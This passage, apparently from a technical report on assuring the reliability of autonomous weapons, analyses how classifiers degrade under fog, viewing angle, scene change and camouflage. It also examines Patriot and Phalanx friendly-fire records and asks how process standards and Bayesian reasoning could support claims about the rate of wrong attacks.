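An average error rate can hide conditions in which the classifier performs much worse. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for estimating reliability separately for each situation. It applies the method to a recent object detector on road images, counting how many of the people in the images the detector found.

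| Condition | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure looks precise because there are many observations, but hardly any of them come from fog. With only 22 people in fog, the true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. These data concern missed pedestrians on ordinary roads rather than wrong attacks, but a weapon could also perform badly in one condition without its overall test results showing it.

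Viewing angle matters at least as much for radar. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken from one, two or three viewing angles, and tested them on images from the other angles. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. With the total number of images fixed, adding training angles did not help. A loitering munition that circles and then dives would image its target from a wide range of angles in a single attack.

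Van Woerden and colleagues simulated snow by covering pictures with small grey dots. Training only the last layer of one network on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. Averaged over all levels of snow, the network kept 54% of its clear-picture accuracy before the training and 36% after it. That works out to an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before and 32% after, so almost all the improvement was on clear pictures. They ran each test only once.

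For the munition, suppose 1% of encounters take place in fog. A test of 30,000 encounters then includes about 300 in fog, and if the munition gets through all of them without failure, they rule out only failure rates above about 1% in fog. If the next campaign falls in a season when 30% of encounters are in fog, a 1% failure rate in fog would by itself give a pfd of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the required bound. Showing that the munition meets the bound separately in each of eight conditions would take about 240,000 clean encounters. Battle damage is another such condition, since burnt-out hulls may be much more common at the front than on a test range.

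### Training data and the battlefield

Developers often lack images of the conditions in which the weapon will operate. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on target detection in thermal images, attributes the shortage of large labelled military datasets to confidentiality. It also notes that thermal images vary with weather, time of day, sensor calibration and viewpoint. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that even existing infrared datasets from drones differ substantially from one another.

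Shaya measured how a change of scene affects radar recognition. Networks trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil were 96.8% accurate on other images from those scenes, but 22.8% accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Removing most of the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, which shows that the background had caused some of the errors. But most of the drop remained, so ignoring the background would not solve the problem.

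Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian images on 3,316 frames of new military video from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, and did not have to tell a tank from a bus. The best score was 29.3% average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. For small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Further training on civilian drone images raised one detector's score on aerial video from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on ground-level video from 26.9% to 18.9%.

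These scores partly reflect how the test was marked. A detector could lose points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside its box, which would hardly matter in combat. All the aerial video came from France and all the ground-level video from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and location are hard to separate. Liezenga and colleagues did not intend these detectors for operational use, and conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

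*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports an even larger drop. One detector's overlap with the true target pixels, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.608, 0.291 and 0.543 on three common datasets, but 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

### An opponent who changes the profile

An opponent, unlike the weather, can look for the weapon's weaknesses and change the profile to exploit them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested detectors trained on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. The test set was 303 real pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially, although the vehicles were close and mostly still clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar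 types of vehicle apart.

Stein and colleagues then used image generators to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This improved mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral camouflage it improved by only 4.4 points, and only after they adapted the generator with real examples. Developers can therefore prepare for known kinds of camouflage, but less well for kinds that are hard to imitate, and the opponent can switch to another kind after the tests.

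Camouflage can also target the detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier work in which specially designed patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment significantly reduced detection under realistic viewing conditions.

Most of this evidence concerns hiding, which makes the munition fail to detect tanks. Wrong attacks are more likely to come from decoys, or from an opponent who makes civilian vehicles resemble military ones. The Voronoi paper suggests that its patterns could help in building future decoys, but it does not measure how often decoys would succeed. An assessor therefore cannot use the camouflage results to estimate how much deception would raise the munition's pfd.

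### When a very low error rate could be credible

Many of these experiments involved hard tasks, such as telling 40 similar vehicles apart or learning from a few hundred pictures. A weapon's task could be much easier. For example, a fixed radar might look for one class of large warship in a stretch of open water closed to merchant shipping. If nothing else there produces a comparable radar return, the decision is almost as simple as Zhao's threshold program. A very low rate of wrong attacks would then be credible, because it would have a physical explanation.

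Shaya's MSTAR result was measured in a fairly narrow setting, with one field and nearly constant viewing angles. The 0.9% error rate is still far too high, but choosing between ten vehicles is harder than separating one distinctive object from everything else. Shaya also suggests a rule that could keep a system within such a setting. The system knows the angle from which it took an image, so it can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest training angle for each vehicle type and refer the decision to an analyst when the difference is large. An autonomous weapon could abort instead.

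The satellite images of ships show that a sparse background is not enough by itself. The tests also have to match the setting of intended use. For the required bound, the classical calculation still needs about 30,000 clean encounters, spread over different days, sea states and vessels, with near-duplicates counted once and results reported for each condition. The encounters should include ferries, fishing boats and other vessels in at least their expected proportions, because a test with only valid targets cannot reveal a wrong attack. A separate team should try to deceive the radar with decoys. The classifier should do no better than chance when the ship is blanked out, which would show that it had not learned to recognise the background.

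A test of this length could support the required bound, but a claim of quasi-perfection would also require measurements of how close other objects come to the threshold. If the strongest return from any ferry or decoy is a tenth of the threshold, the assessor has a physical reason to expect wrong attacks to be extremely rare. If one ferry reached 95% of the threshold, a slightly larger ferry might cause a wrong attack, even after 30,000 clean encounters.

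## Service history of legacy weapons

Some weapons already in service can fire without a human decision on each target. If one of them has operated for decades and rarely attacked the wrong target, its record might justify some confidence in a new weapon that does the same job. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. For the munition, the argument would have to support θ, the prior confidence in the engineering goal.

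### What a service record must contain

A proven-in-use argument treats past service as one long test, so the service record must meet the conditions for a valid test. It must include the number of demands, because hours in which a weapon made no decisions are no evidence about its decisions. The weapon must have stayed the same throughout and must match the one under assessment, and its past conditions of use must match the intended ones. Someone must also have noticed and recorded every failure.

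IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past experience only of an identical system under identical conditions of use, so even a slight change to either rules it out, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Salako, Strigini and Zhao think one could reasonably object that this is too harsh. Small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

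Civil aviation guidance is more flexible. DO-178C, which aviation authorities recognise for airborne software, allows some certification credit for service history if the applicant can show equivalent safety. The credit depends on the length of the history, its error rate, the stability of the software, the effect of any modifications and the similarity between the old and new environments. It also depends on how well the supplier controlled changes and users reported problems, so a long record with poor reporting may receive no credit.

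### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify the objects its radar tracks and show the results as icons on the crew's screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge, called IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

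During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 batteries, 30 days of operations and 41,000 coalition sorties. If every battery ran around the clock, their combined operating time was about 43,000 hours, or 4,800 hours per ballistic missile engaged.

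How reliably Patriot spared friendly aircraft depends on what counts as a demand. The table gives three possible definitions and, for each, a 95% upper bound on the failure probability, assuming the demands are independent.

| What counts as one demand | Demands | Wrong engagements | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engagement by a US battery | 11 | 2 | 47% |
| A coalition sortie | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 6,500 |
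| One battery's chance to observe one sortie | about 2.5 million | 2 | 1 in 390,000 |

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives an error rate of 18%, based on the 11 engagements. This is the share of Patriot's shots that were wrong. It is not a pfd, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly ignored.

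The figure of 2.5 million is the number of sorties multiplied by the number of batteries, and it agrees with the Defense Science Board's remark that possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". It is far too high as a count of demands, because many batteries would have been nowhere near a given aircraft, and several batteries watching the same aircraft are not independent tests. Sorties are the closest equivalent of the munition's encounters, and Patriot's record does not support the required bound of 1 in 10,000 when demands are counted by sortie.

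Even the sortie count includes many easy cases. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, concludes that a reply to Patriot's encrypted IFF challenge would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The aircraft most at risk were therefore those that gave no IFF reply while flying a path that resembled a missile's, and the total number of sorties does not show how many of these there were.

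The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace.

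A human crew decided to fire, but they had only about a minute and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that they had followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

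### A changing system and an incomplete record

Patriot also fails the condition that the system must stay the same. According to Hawley, it began as a defence against aircraft and became mainly one against ballistic missiles after 1991, while its crews gradually went from operating it by hand to supervising its automation. The Arms Control Association reports that US forces had three versions of the interceptor missile in 2003, and that the newest made two of the nine missile kills.

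After the losses, the Army changed the system again, listing hardware modifications, software changes and new tactics among its improvements (U.S. Army, 2004). DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, describes trials of another major software release. The trials began in 2012 and ended with a second regression test, which checks that changes have not broken existing functions. These changes may well have made Patriot safer, but under IEC 61508's conditions each one would interrupt the service record.

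Friendly-fire losses of aircraft are unusually easy to record, since an air force knows how many aircraft it has and investigates when one does not return. The Defense Science Board still often had too little data to determine the exact causes. Successes can be harder to establish. The Board declared eight of the nine missile engagements successful because enough other sensors had observed them, but it could call the ninth only a probable success. The 1991 Gulf War led to a long public dispute over Patriot's performance. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the two official Army studies and a competing analysis by two MIT scientists.

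Total operating hours can mislead, as one failure from that war shows. A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The cause, according to the official report quoted in an article by The Register (2004), also available in the AI Incident Database, was a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. Thousands of hours of short runs might never have revealed that fault.

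People also have to act on the failures they record. Hawley reports that operational tests before 2003 showed that Patriot's software could misclassify the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not cover it. An assessor who looked only at combat use would have missed this evidence.

### Phalanx and USS Gettysburg

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects by itself. The crew switches this mode on and stops the gun if necessary. A demand is therefore any object that the gun evaluates in automatic mode. Years at sea are a poor guide to the number of demands, because crews do not always keep the gun in that mode. Real attacks are also rare, so decades of a navy's service history may include very few enemy missiles.

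In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of reflective material, to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, operating in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. If the rounds had fallen into the sea, the crews might have treated the incident as harmless, and a count of friendly-fire damage would have left it out, but an assessor of wrong attacks would have counted it as the same failure.

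A failure can also be hard to attribute. In a 1996 exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to shoot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The gun had locked on to the aircraft, but the investigation found that an officer had given the firing order too early. An assessor who blames only the officer leaves the failure out of the gun's record, even though a fully autonomous gun would still have to tell the aircraft from the target.

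In a more recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The jet was returning to its aircraft carrier during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had misidentified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The cruiser also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed it. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to Janes.

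Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, lists a lack of integrated training among the causes. The number of demands is again unclear, because the cruiser had operated near friendly jets for weeks but rarely during missile and drone attacks. The two engagements that night were also not independent, because the same ship and crew carried them out within minutes of each other.

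Even an obvious loss may be attributed to the wrong weapon. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15 fighters over Kuwait. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that early findings blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is correct, the losses should not count against Kuwait's ground-based air defences.

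Patriot, Phalanx and the Gettysburg's missiles all had human crews, so their records do not directly apply to an autonomous function. Whenever a crew stopped the system from firing at a friendly aircraft, the engagement record shows no failure, but an autonomous weapon would have fired. The record therefore overstates the machine's reliability unless it also lists every such intervention. However, some wrong engagements may have been the crew's fault, and an autonomous weapon might have avoided them.

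### Carrying a record into a new environment

Salako and colleagues offer a way to give some credit to a record from different conditions. They call the old situation A and the new one B. The assessor states a probability φ, called confidence in improvement, that the pfd in B is no worse than in A. Besides ε, p and θ, the calculation requires the lowest pfd achievable in practice and the numbers of failure-free demands in A and B.

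In their example, a company has tested a self-driving car in City A and wants to use it in City B. The company is fairly confident, with probability φ, that roads and weather in City B are no harder for the car. Zhao and colleagues had earlier worked out figures for this situation. The car has already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed in City A. If φ is 1, those miles count fully in City B, and the car needs no further testing. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million more miles in City B, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million more.

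A φ of 0.8 sounds favourable, but the car would then need far more miles in B than it needed in A. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues gave the assessor a prior belief about the engineering goal only for City A. Salako and colleagues also consider an assessor who has the same confidence θ in each city. Provided φ is greater than θ, the conservative confidence in B after a clean demands in A and b in B is

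G / (G + S + W), where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

S = (φ − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

W = (1 − φ)(1 − r)ᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ

and r is the lowest achievable pfd. G stands for a system that just meets its goal in both places, and S for one that narrowly misses the required bound in both. W stands for a system that is superb in A but narrowly misses the bound in B. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on a system so bad in A that a single clean demand there rules it out.

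Suppose the munition has completed 7,550 clean encounters over open steppe, and the army now wants to use it near farming villages. As before, p is 1 in 10,000, ε is 1 in 1,000,000 and θ is 0.9, and r is taken as 1 in a billion. The table shows how many clean encounters near the villages the munition needs for 95% confidence.

| Confidence φ that the villages are no harder | Further clean encounters needed |
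|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1,190 |
| 0.95 | 5,090 |
| 0.9 or lower (but above 0.1) | 8,810 |

An assessor who ignored the steppe record and relied only on θ for the villages would need 7,550. The old record is therefore very useful when φ is close to 1, but it increases the requirement when φ is 0.9. When φ is at or below θ, its exact value makes no difference, as Salako and colleagues also found for the car.

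The evidence for φ has to come from outside the calculation. Salako and colleagues suggest sources such as historical evidence about similar systems, used prudently, and a deliberately stressful test environment. If difficult types of demand are more common in testing than in operation, and each type has the same failure probability in both, then the overall pfd in operation can be no higher than in testing. This argument could apply to a munition tested among decoys and civilian traffic and then used on open steppe. It would not apply to one tested on steppe and then used in villages, where difficult demands would be more common.

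### When more success lowers confidence

Additional success in A at first increases the confidence we can have in B, but can eventually reduce it. Suppose φ is 0.95 and the munition also completes 7,550 clean encounters near the villages.

| Clean encounters over steppe | Guaranteed confidence in the bound near villages |
|---|---|
| 7,550 | 96.0% |
| 46,000 | 97.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 93.0% |
| 5,000,000 | 20% |

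The first few thousand clean encounters over steppe mostly count against S, the munition that narrowly misses the bound in both places. They hardly count against W, which has a pfd of 1 in a billion over steppe and would almost never fail there. Over several million encounters, even a munition that only just met its goal of 1 in 1,000,000 would probably fail at least once. If there are still no failures by then, the best explanation under the worst prior is W, which is superb over steppe but inadequate near villages. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case.

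Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which excellent performance in A implies inadequate performance in B, because experience would not usually support it. However, none of the beliefs they considered rules out this prior, so an assessor who wants to exclude it would have to justify another belief. One possibility is evidence that the chance of improvement does not depend on the system's reliability in A, but they had not yet fully solved this case.

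For a weapon, the suspicious prior is not always absurd. A munition might have a perfect record over steppe because it encountered only tanks there. Millions more encounters with tanks would not show whether it can recognise a school bus. An assessor can find out whether the old record tested this by counting the civilian vehicles in it, which would be more useful than extending the record.

### Records that do not establish what happened

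The calculations so far concern only failure-free records, but real service histories contain failures of different kinds. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a miss). A detailed log distinguishes false alarms from misses, while a coarse log gives only the total number of failures.

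The log's level of detail doesn't affect how much testing is required if there are no failures, but it can matter greatly after one. In one example, an assessor has 95% confidence after about 900 billion failure-free decisions, and then the monitor fails once. Restoring that confidence takes about 10 billion more failure-free decisions with a coarse log and about 10 trillion with a detailed one, provided that with the detailed log the assessor can also justify a lower limit on the probability of each kind of failure. If the assessor can justify only a lower limit on the two probabilities combined, no amount of failure-free operation will restore it.

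An assessor with a less detailed log can reach a more favourable conclusion, because the worst prior for a detailed log may assume that a good monitor's rare failures are practically all misses. Under that prior, a single false alarm is very strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. A coarse log does not identify the failure as a false alarm, so the calculation treats it as a failure that a good monitor might occasionally make. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees a cautious answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor uses.

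Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest result, which is safe whichever combination occurred. For example, if a log records two failures but not their types, the assessor considers two false alarms, two misses, and one of each.

Patriot's failures include both false alarms (its attacks on the two friendly aircraft) and a miss (the Scud at Dhahran). *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) also reports that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. A log that recorded all of these only as "failures" would create the problem that Salako and Muhammad describe, and would be especially misleading as evidence for a claim about wrong attacks alone.

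Strike records can be even less informative, because they may not show whether a failure happened. Salako and Muhammad assume that someone has correctly determined what the monitor should have done, independently of its output, and they do not model uncertainty about those judgments. After a munition has destroyed a vehicle, the only description of the target may be the label from the munition's classifier. If the army copies this label into the record, every such attack will appear correct.

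An assessor can apply the same cautious reasoning to unidentified targets, although this goes beyond Salako and Muhammad's theorems. Suppose the munition has completed 30,000 encounters with no known wrong attack, but nobody established what it hit in 20 of them. The record supports the required bound of 1 in 10,000 if all 20 targets were valid, but only about 1 in 1,000 if all 20 were wrong. The assessor should use the weaker bound until someone identifies the targets, for instance from another drone's video or an inspection of the wreckage.

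### When an image classifier takes over

Suppose an army had a legacy weapon with an excellent record by all these standards, and replaced its radar and classification rules with a camera and a neural network. The record would still support claims about the unchanged parts, such as the airframe, the warhead and perhaps the code that keeps the weapon inside its permitted area. But it would contain no demands on the new classifier, which has different inputs and makes different mistakes.

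The Tornado inquiry illustrates the difference. Investigators could trace the misclassification to criteria that were too broad, and engineers could work out which other flight paths would satisfy them. Years of service without such errors would be evidence about those rules, but would not show whether a network can tell a tank from a tractor under a tarpaulin. Unfamiliar battlefield conditions would be a further problem.

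The formula allows A and B to be different systems, so an assessor could still use φ by claiming that the classifier is probably no worse than the rules it replaces. The old record does not show how likely that claim is to be true. The evidence would have to come from comparing the two on the same encounters, or from a history of similar replacements in which people checked the outcome. Without such evidence, even a φ of 0.9 would be hard to defend, and at that level the old record does not shorten the munition's test.

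Old records can still help developers design the test. They show what the weapon encountered, how often civilian or friendly objects were present, and which situations led to mistakes. If the legacy weapon also saved camera images and someone independently identified the objects in them, developers can run the new classifier on those images and count its errors. Developers cannot use Patriot's radar tracks this way because the tracks contain no images.

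## Assurance of the development process

A new classifier has no service record, but an assessor can still examine how its developers worked. Engineers who write software for airliners and reactors follow process standards, which prescribe the reviews, analyses and tests to carry out and document. If following a standard reliably leads to good software, compliance might justify θ, the prior confidence in the engineering goal, before the munition's first test encounter.

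### What the standards require

DO-178C, the civil aviation standard, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. The effects in the table come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of assurance objectives for Levels A to D.

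| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Assurance objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | none |

Many of the objectives concern documents and code rather than the running program. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also measure how much of the code their tests cover. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the munition is required to abort when it leaves its area or loses track of the object, the tests must show that either condition alone triggers the abort.

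IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for the probability of failure. SIL 3 covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per demand, and SIL 4 covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces an annex of the standard for existing software, which gives the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence as 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These figures come from the classical calculation for the strict end of each range. For new software, the standard instead recommends development techniques, with more demanding ones at higher levels.

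MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, rates software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do. Software that could kill someone with nobody able to intervene falls into the highest class. Its developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If they don't finish this work, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

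### From an integrity level to a failure rate

Each SIL has a target range, but doing everything recommended for SIL 4 does not prove that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If it did, the developers could show that the munition meets the required bound without a single test encounter.

DO-178C rules out the equivalent inference for aircraft. According to the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Strigini and Povyakalo object to the inference in general. They accept that good practices probably reduce the number of faults, but they know of no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of practices will keep the failure probability below a given threshold. Even knowing the number of remaining faults would not be enough to bound that probability, because one fault that causes a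 failure in one encounter in ten is far worse than a hundred faults that each cause a failure in one encounter in a billion.

The inference is also easy to get wrong for the munition. IEC 61508 uses its per-demand ranges only for functions needed no more than about once a year. The munition has ten encounters an hour, so it belongs on the standard's other scale, which is measured in dangerous failures per hour. Its required bound, about one failure in 1,000 hours, is a hundred times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. SIL 4 on this scale means less than one failure in 100 million hours, and a list of completed reviews does not establish a rate that low.

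### Process evidence as a reason to expect no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo propose using the same evidence to support a different claim, about the probability that sufficiently simple software has no faults.

Rushby and colleagues use this idea to explain why certification works. Developers of critical software do not expect the final assurance activities to find faults, and finding any would cast serious doubt on the development process. The activities must therefore be valuable because they increase confidence. On this theory, the extra objectives at Level A make an assessor more confident than at Level C that the software is fault-free. The probability that the software will survive any number of demands is at least as high as this confidence.

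An assessor still has to express that confidence as a probability. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two arguments for doing so, one from the record of earlier products and one from the known effectiveness of verification. To illustrate the argument from verification, suppose that similar programs averaged two faults before verification and that verification finds 95% of faults, leaving an average of 0.1. If faults occur independently, the probability that the program has none is about 90%, and the munition needs about 6,900 clean encounters to reach 95% confidence in its required bound. If verification finds only 80% of faults, the probability drops to 67% and the munition needs about 22,300 clean encounters.

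The effectiveness of verification is therefore crucial, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many faults it missed. Faults tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical software library in which about 80% of the components showed no defect. Clustering makes it more likely that any one component is fault-free, but developers who find one fault in a component should expect to find others there.

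Process evidence can reveal faults that a long test would miss. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails because a counter returns to zero. A reviewer who checked what happens at the counter's limit could find the fault in minutes. They use the example to argue against assigning failure probabilities to software at all. That conclusion seems too strong, although Patriot's tracking error at Dhahran was a similar fault.

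### How to test the theory

Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to find out what probabilities of fault-freeness the aviation standard can support. One was to ask certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of seven objectives would ever fail because of a flaw in the detailed requirements. The other was to count how many such systems had been in use without ever failing that way. They acknowledged that both approaches had weaknesses. For example, a system that has not failed may still have faults.

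They also wanted to check whether the evidence would be sufficient for an aircraft type's whole service life. Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. No reasonable prior could make 1,000 flights enough evidence for the fleet's lifetime. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next few months with a larger fleet, and so on.

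An army could introduce a munition in the same gradual way, starting with a few dozen, as long as someone established what each one hit before the army ordered more.

### The record of aviation software

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reviews the results of the standard's previous version after 22 years of use. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure. Daniels calls this "comforting and surprising", because even Level A software is far from free of defects.

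However, Daniels found no public data on the defect rates achieved at Level A or on how defect rates differ between levels. One study he cites analysed aircraft software without running it and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. These levels differ by only two objectives in the current version of the standard, so the result is weak evidence about whether the standard as a whole works. Daniels proposed having teams verify the same existing software to different levels and comparing the defects they found with the effort they spent. He doubted that industry would release historical data, or even that such data existed.

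The good safety record also has other possible explanations. Daniels worries that aviation may have relied less on automation than people supposed. In one incident, a unit that supplies flight data failed and upset a Boeing 777, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thinks that safety culture, experience and conservatism may have contributed too, and that outsourcing could weaken them. None of these factors would protect a munition that attacks without a human decision.

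In most of the incidents Daniels considers, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. One example is the Lufthansa A320 overrun at Warsaw. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, fit the same pattern. The flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, as its design allowed.

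An assessor of the munition therefore has to define "fault-free". Strigini and Povyakalo count anything that would violate the safety requirements in use as a fault. A subcontractor may want to show only that its code matches the written specification. The aviation record mainly supports confidence in that narrower claim. The same claim would have been true of Patriot's classification software in 2003 if the software had correctly applied criteria that were too broad.

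### Learning from earlier products of the same process

Developers often argue that their new software can be trusted because their earlier systems have never failed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues express this argument mathematically in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018). They treat each product as a random draw from all the programs that the development process could have produced. An unknown share of these programs, u, is perfect. Each earlier product that works without failure is evidence that u is high.

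In their simplified example, every imperfect product has the same known pfd, π. A product passes n demands either because it is perfect or because it is imperfect and lucky. The chance that k products all pass is then

[u + (1 − u)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ.

Suppose the assessor's only prior belief is 95% confidence that at least 90% of the programs are perfect. The worst prior puts 95% probability on processes where the proportion is exactly 90% and the other 5% on processes where it is slightly lower. Both kinds of process are equally likely to produce a clean record, so the doubt stays at 5% no matter how many earlier products succeeded.

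The assessor can learn from a run of perfect products if they are also 90% confident that u is at least 99%. A process with u at 90% has a 35% chance of producing ten perfect products in a row, compared with 90% for a process with u at 99%, so ten successes favour the better process. The table shows how much they reduce the 5% doubt that u is at least 90%.

| Earlier products | Failure-free demands on each | Pfd of an imperfect product | Remaining doubt |
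|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.96% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

If imperfect products fail once in 1,000 demands, running the same ten products a hundred times longer adds almost nothing. Practically all imperfect products would have failed within the first 10,000 demands, so the assessor already knows that the ten are perfect. The assessor still doesn't know how often the process produces a perfect product, and can learn that only by testing more products. If imperfect products fail once in a million demands, 99% of them pass a test of 10,000, so the assessor learns hardly anything from a pass.

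The stated beliefs are also very favourable before the assessor has looked at any of the earlier products. Even in the worst case, they imply a 93.6% chance that the next product is perfect. That probability alone would reduce the munition's test to about 2,600 encounters.

Littlewood and Wright (1995) presented an earlier version of this approach in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, and assumed much less in some of their examples. In one, the assessor initially gives a new product a 6% chance of surviving ten million demands. If three earlier products have each survived that many, the chance rises to 75%. If the new product itself has survived ten million demands, its chance of surviving another ten million is 96%, and the record of the other three raises this to 99%.

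A product that survives ten million demands almost certainly has a pfd below 1 in 1,000,000. An assessor could therefore use the 75% chance of survival as θ for the munition, which would reduce its test from about 30,000 encounters to about 18,600. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that, as demands increase, the chance of survival approaches n/(n+1), where n is the number of earlier successes. If so, a θ of 0.9 would require nine earlier successful products. These results assume particular prior curves rather than the worst case, so they may not be conservative. With a curve that assumed a very low average pfd, the three earlier products raised the chance of survival only from 96.9% to 97.0%.

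### When a clean record increases doubt

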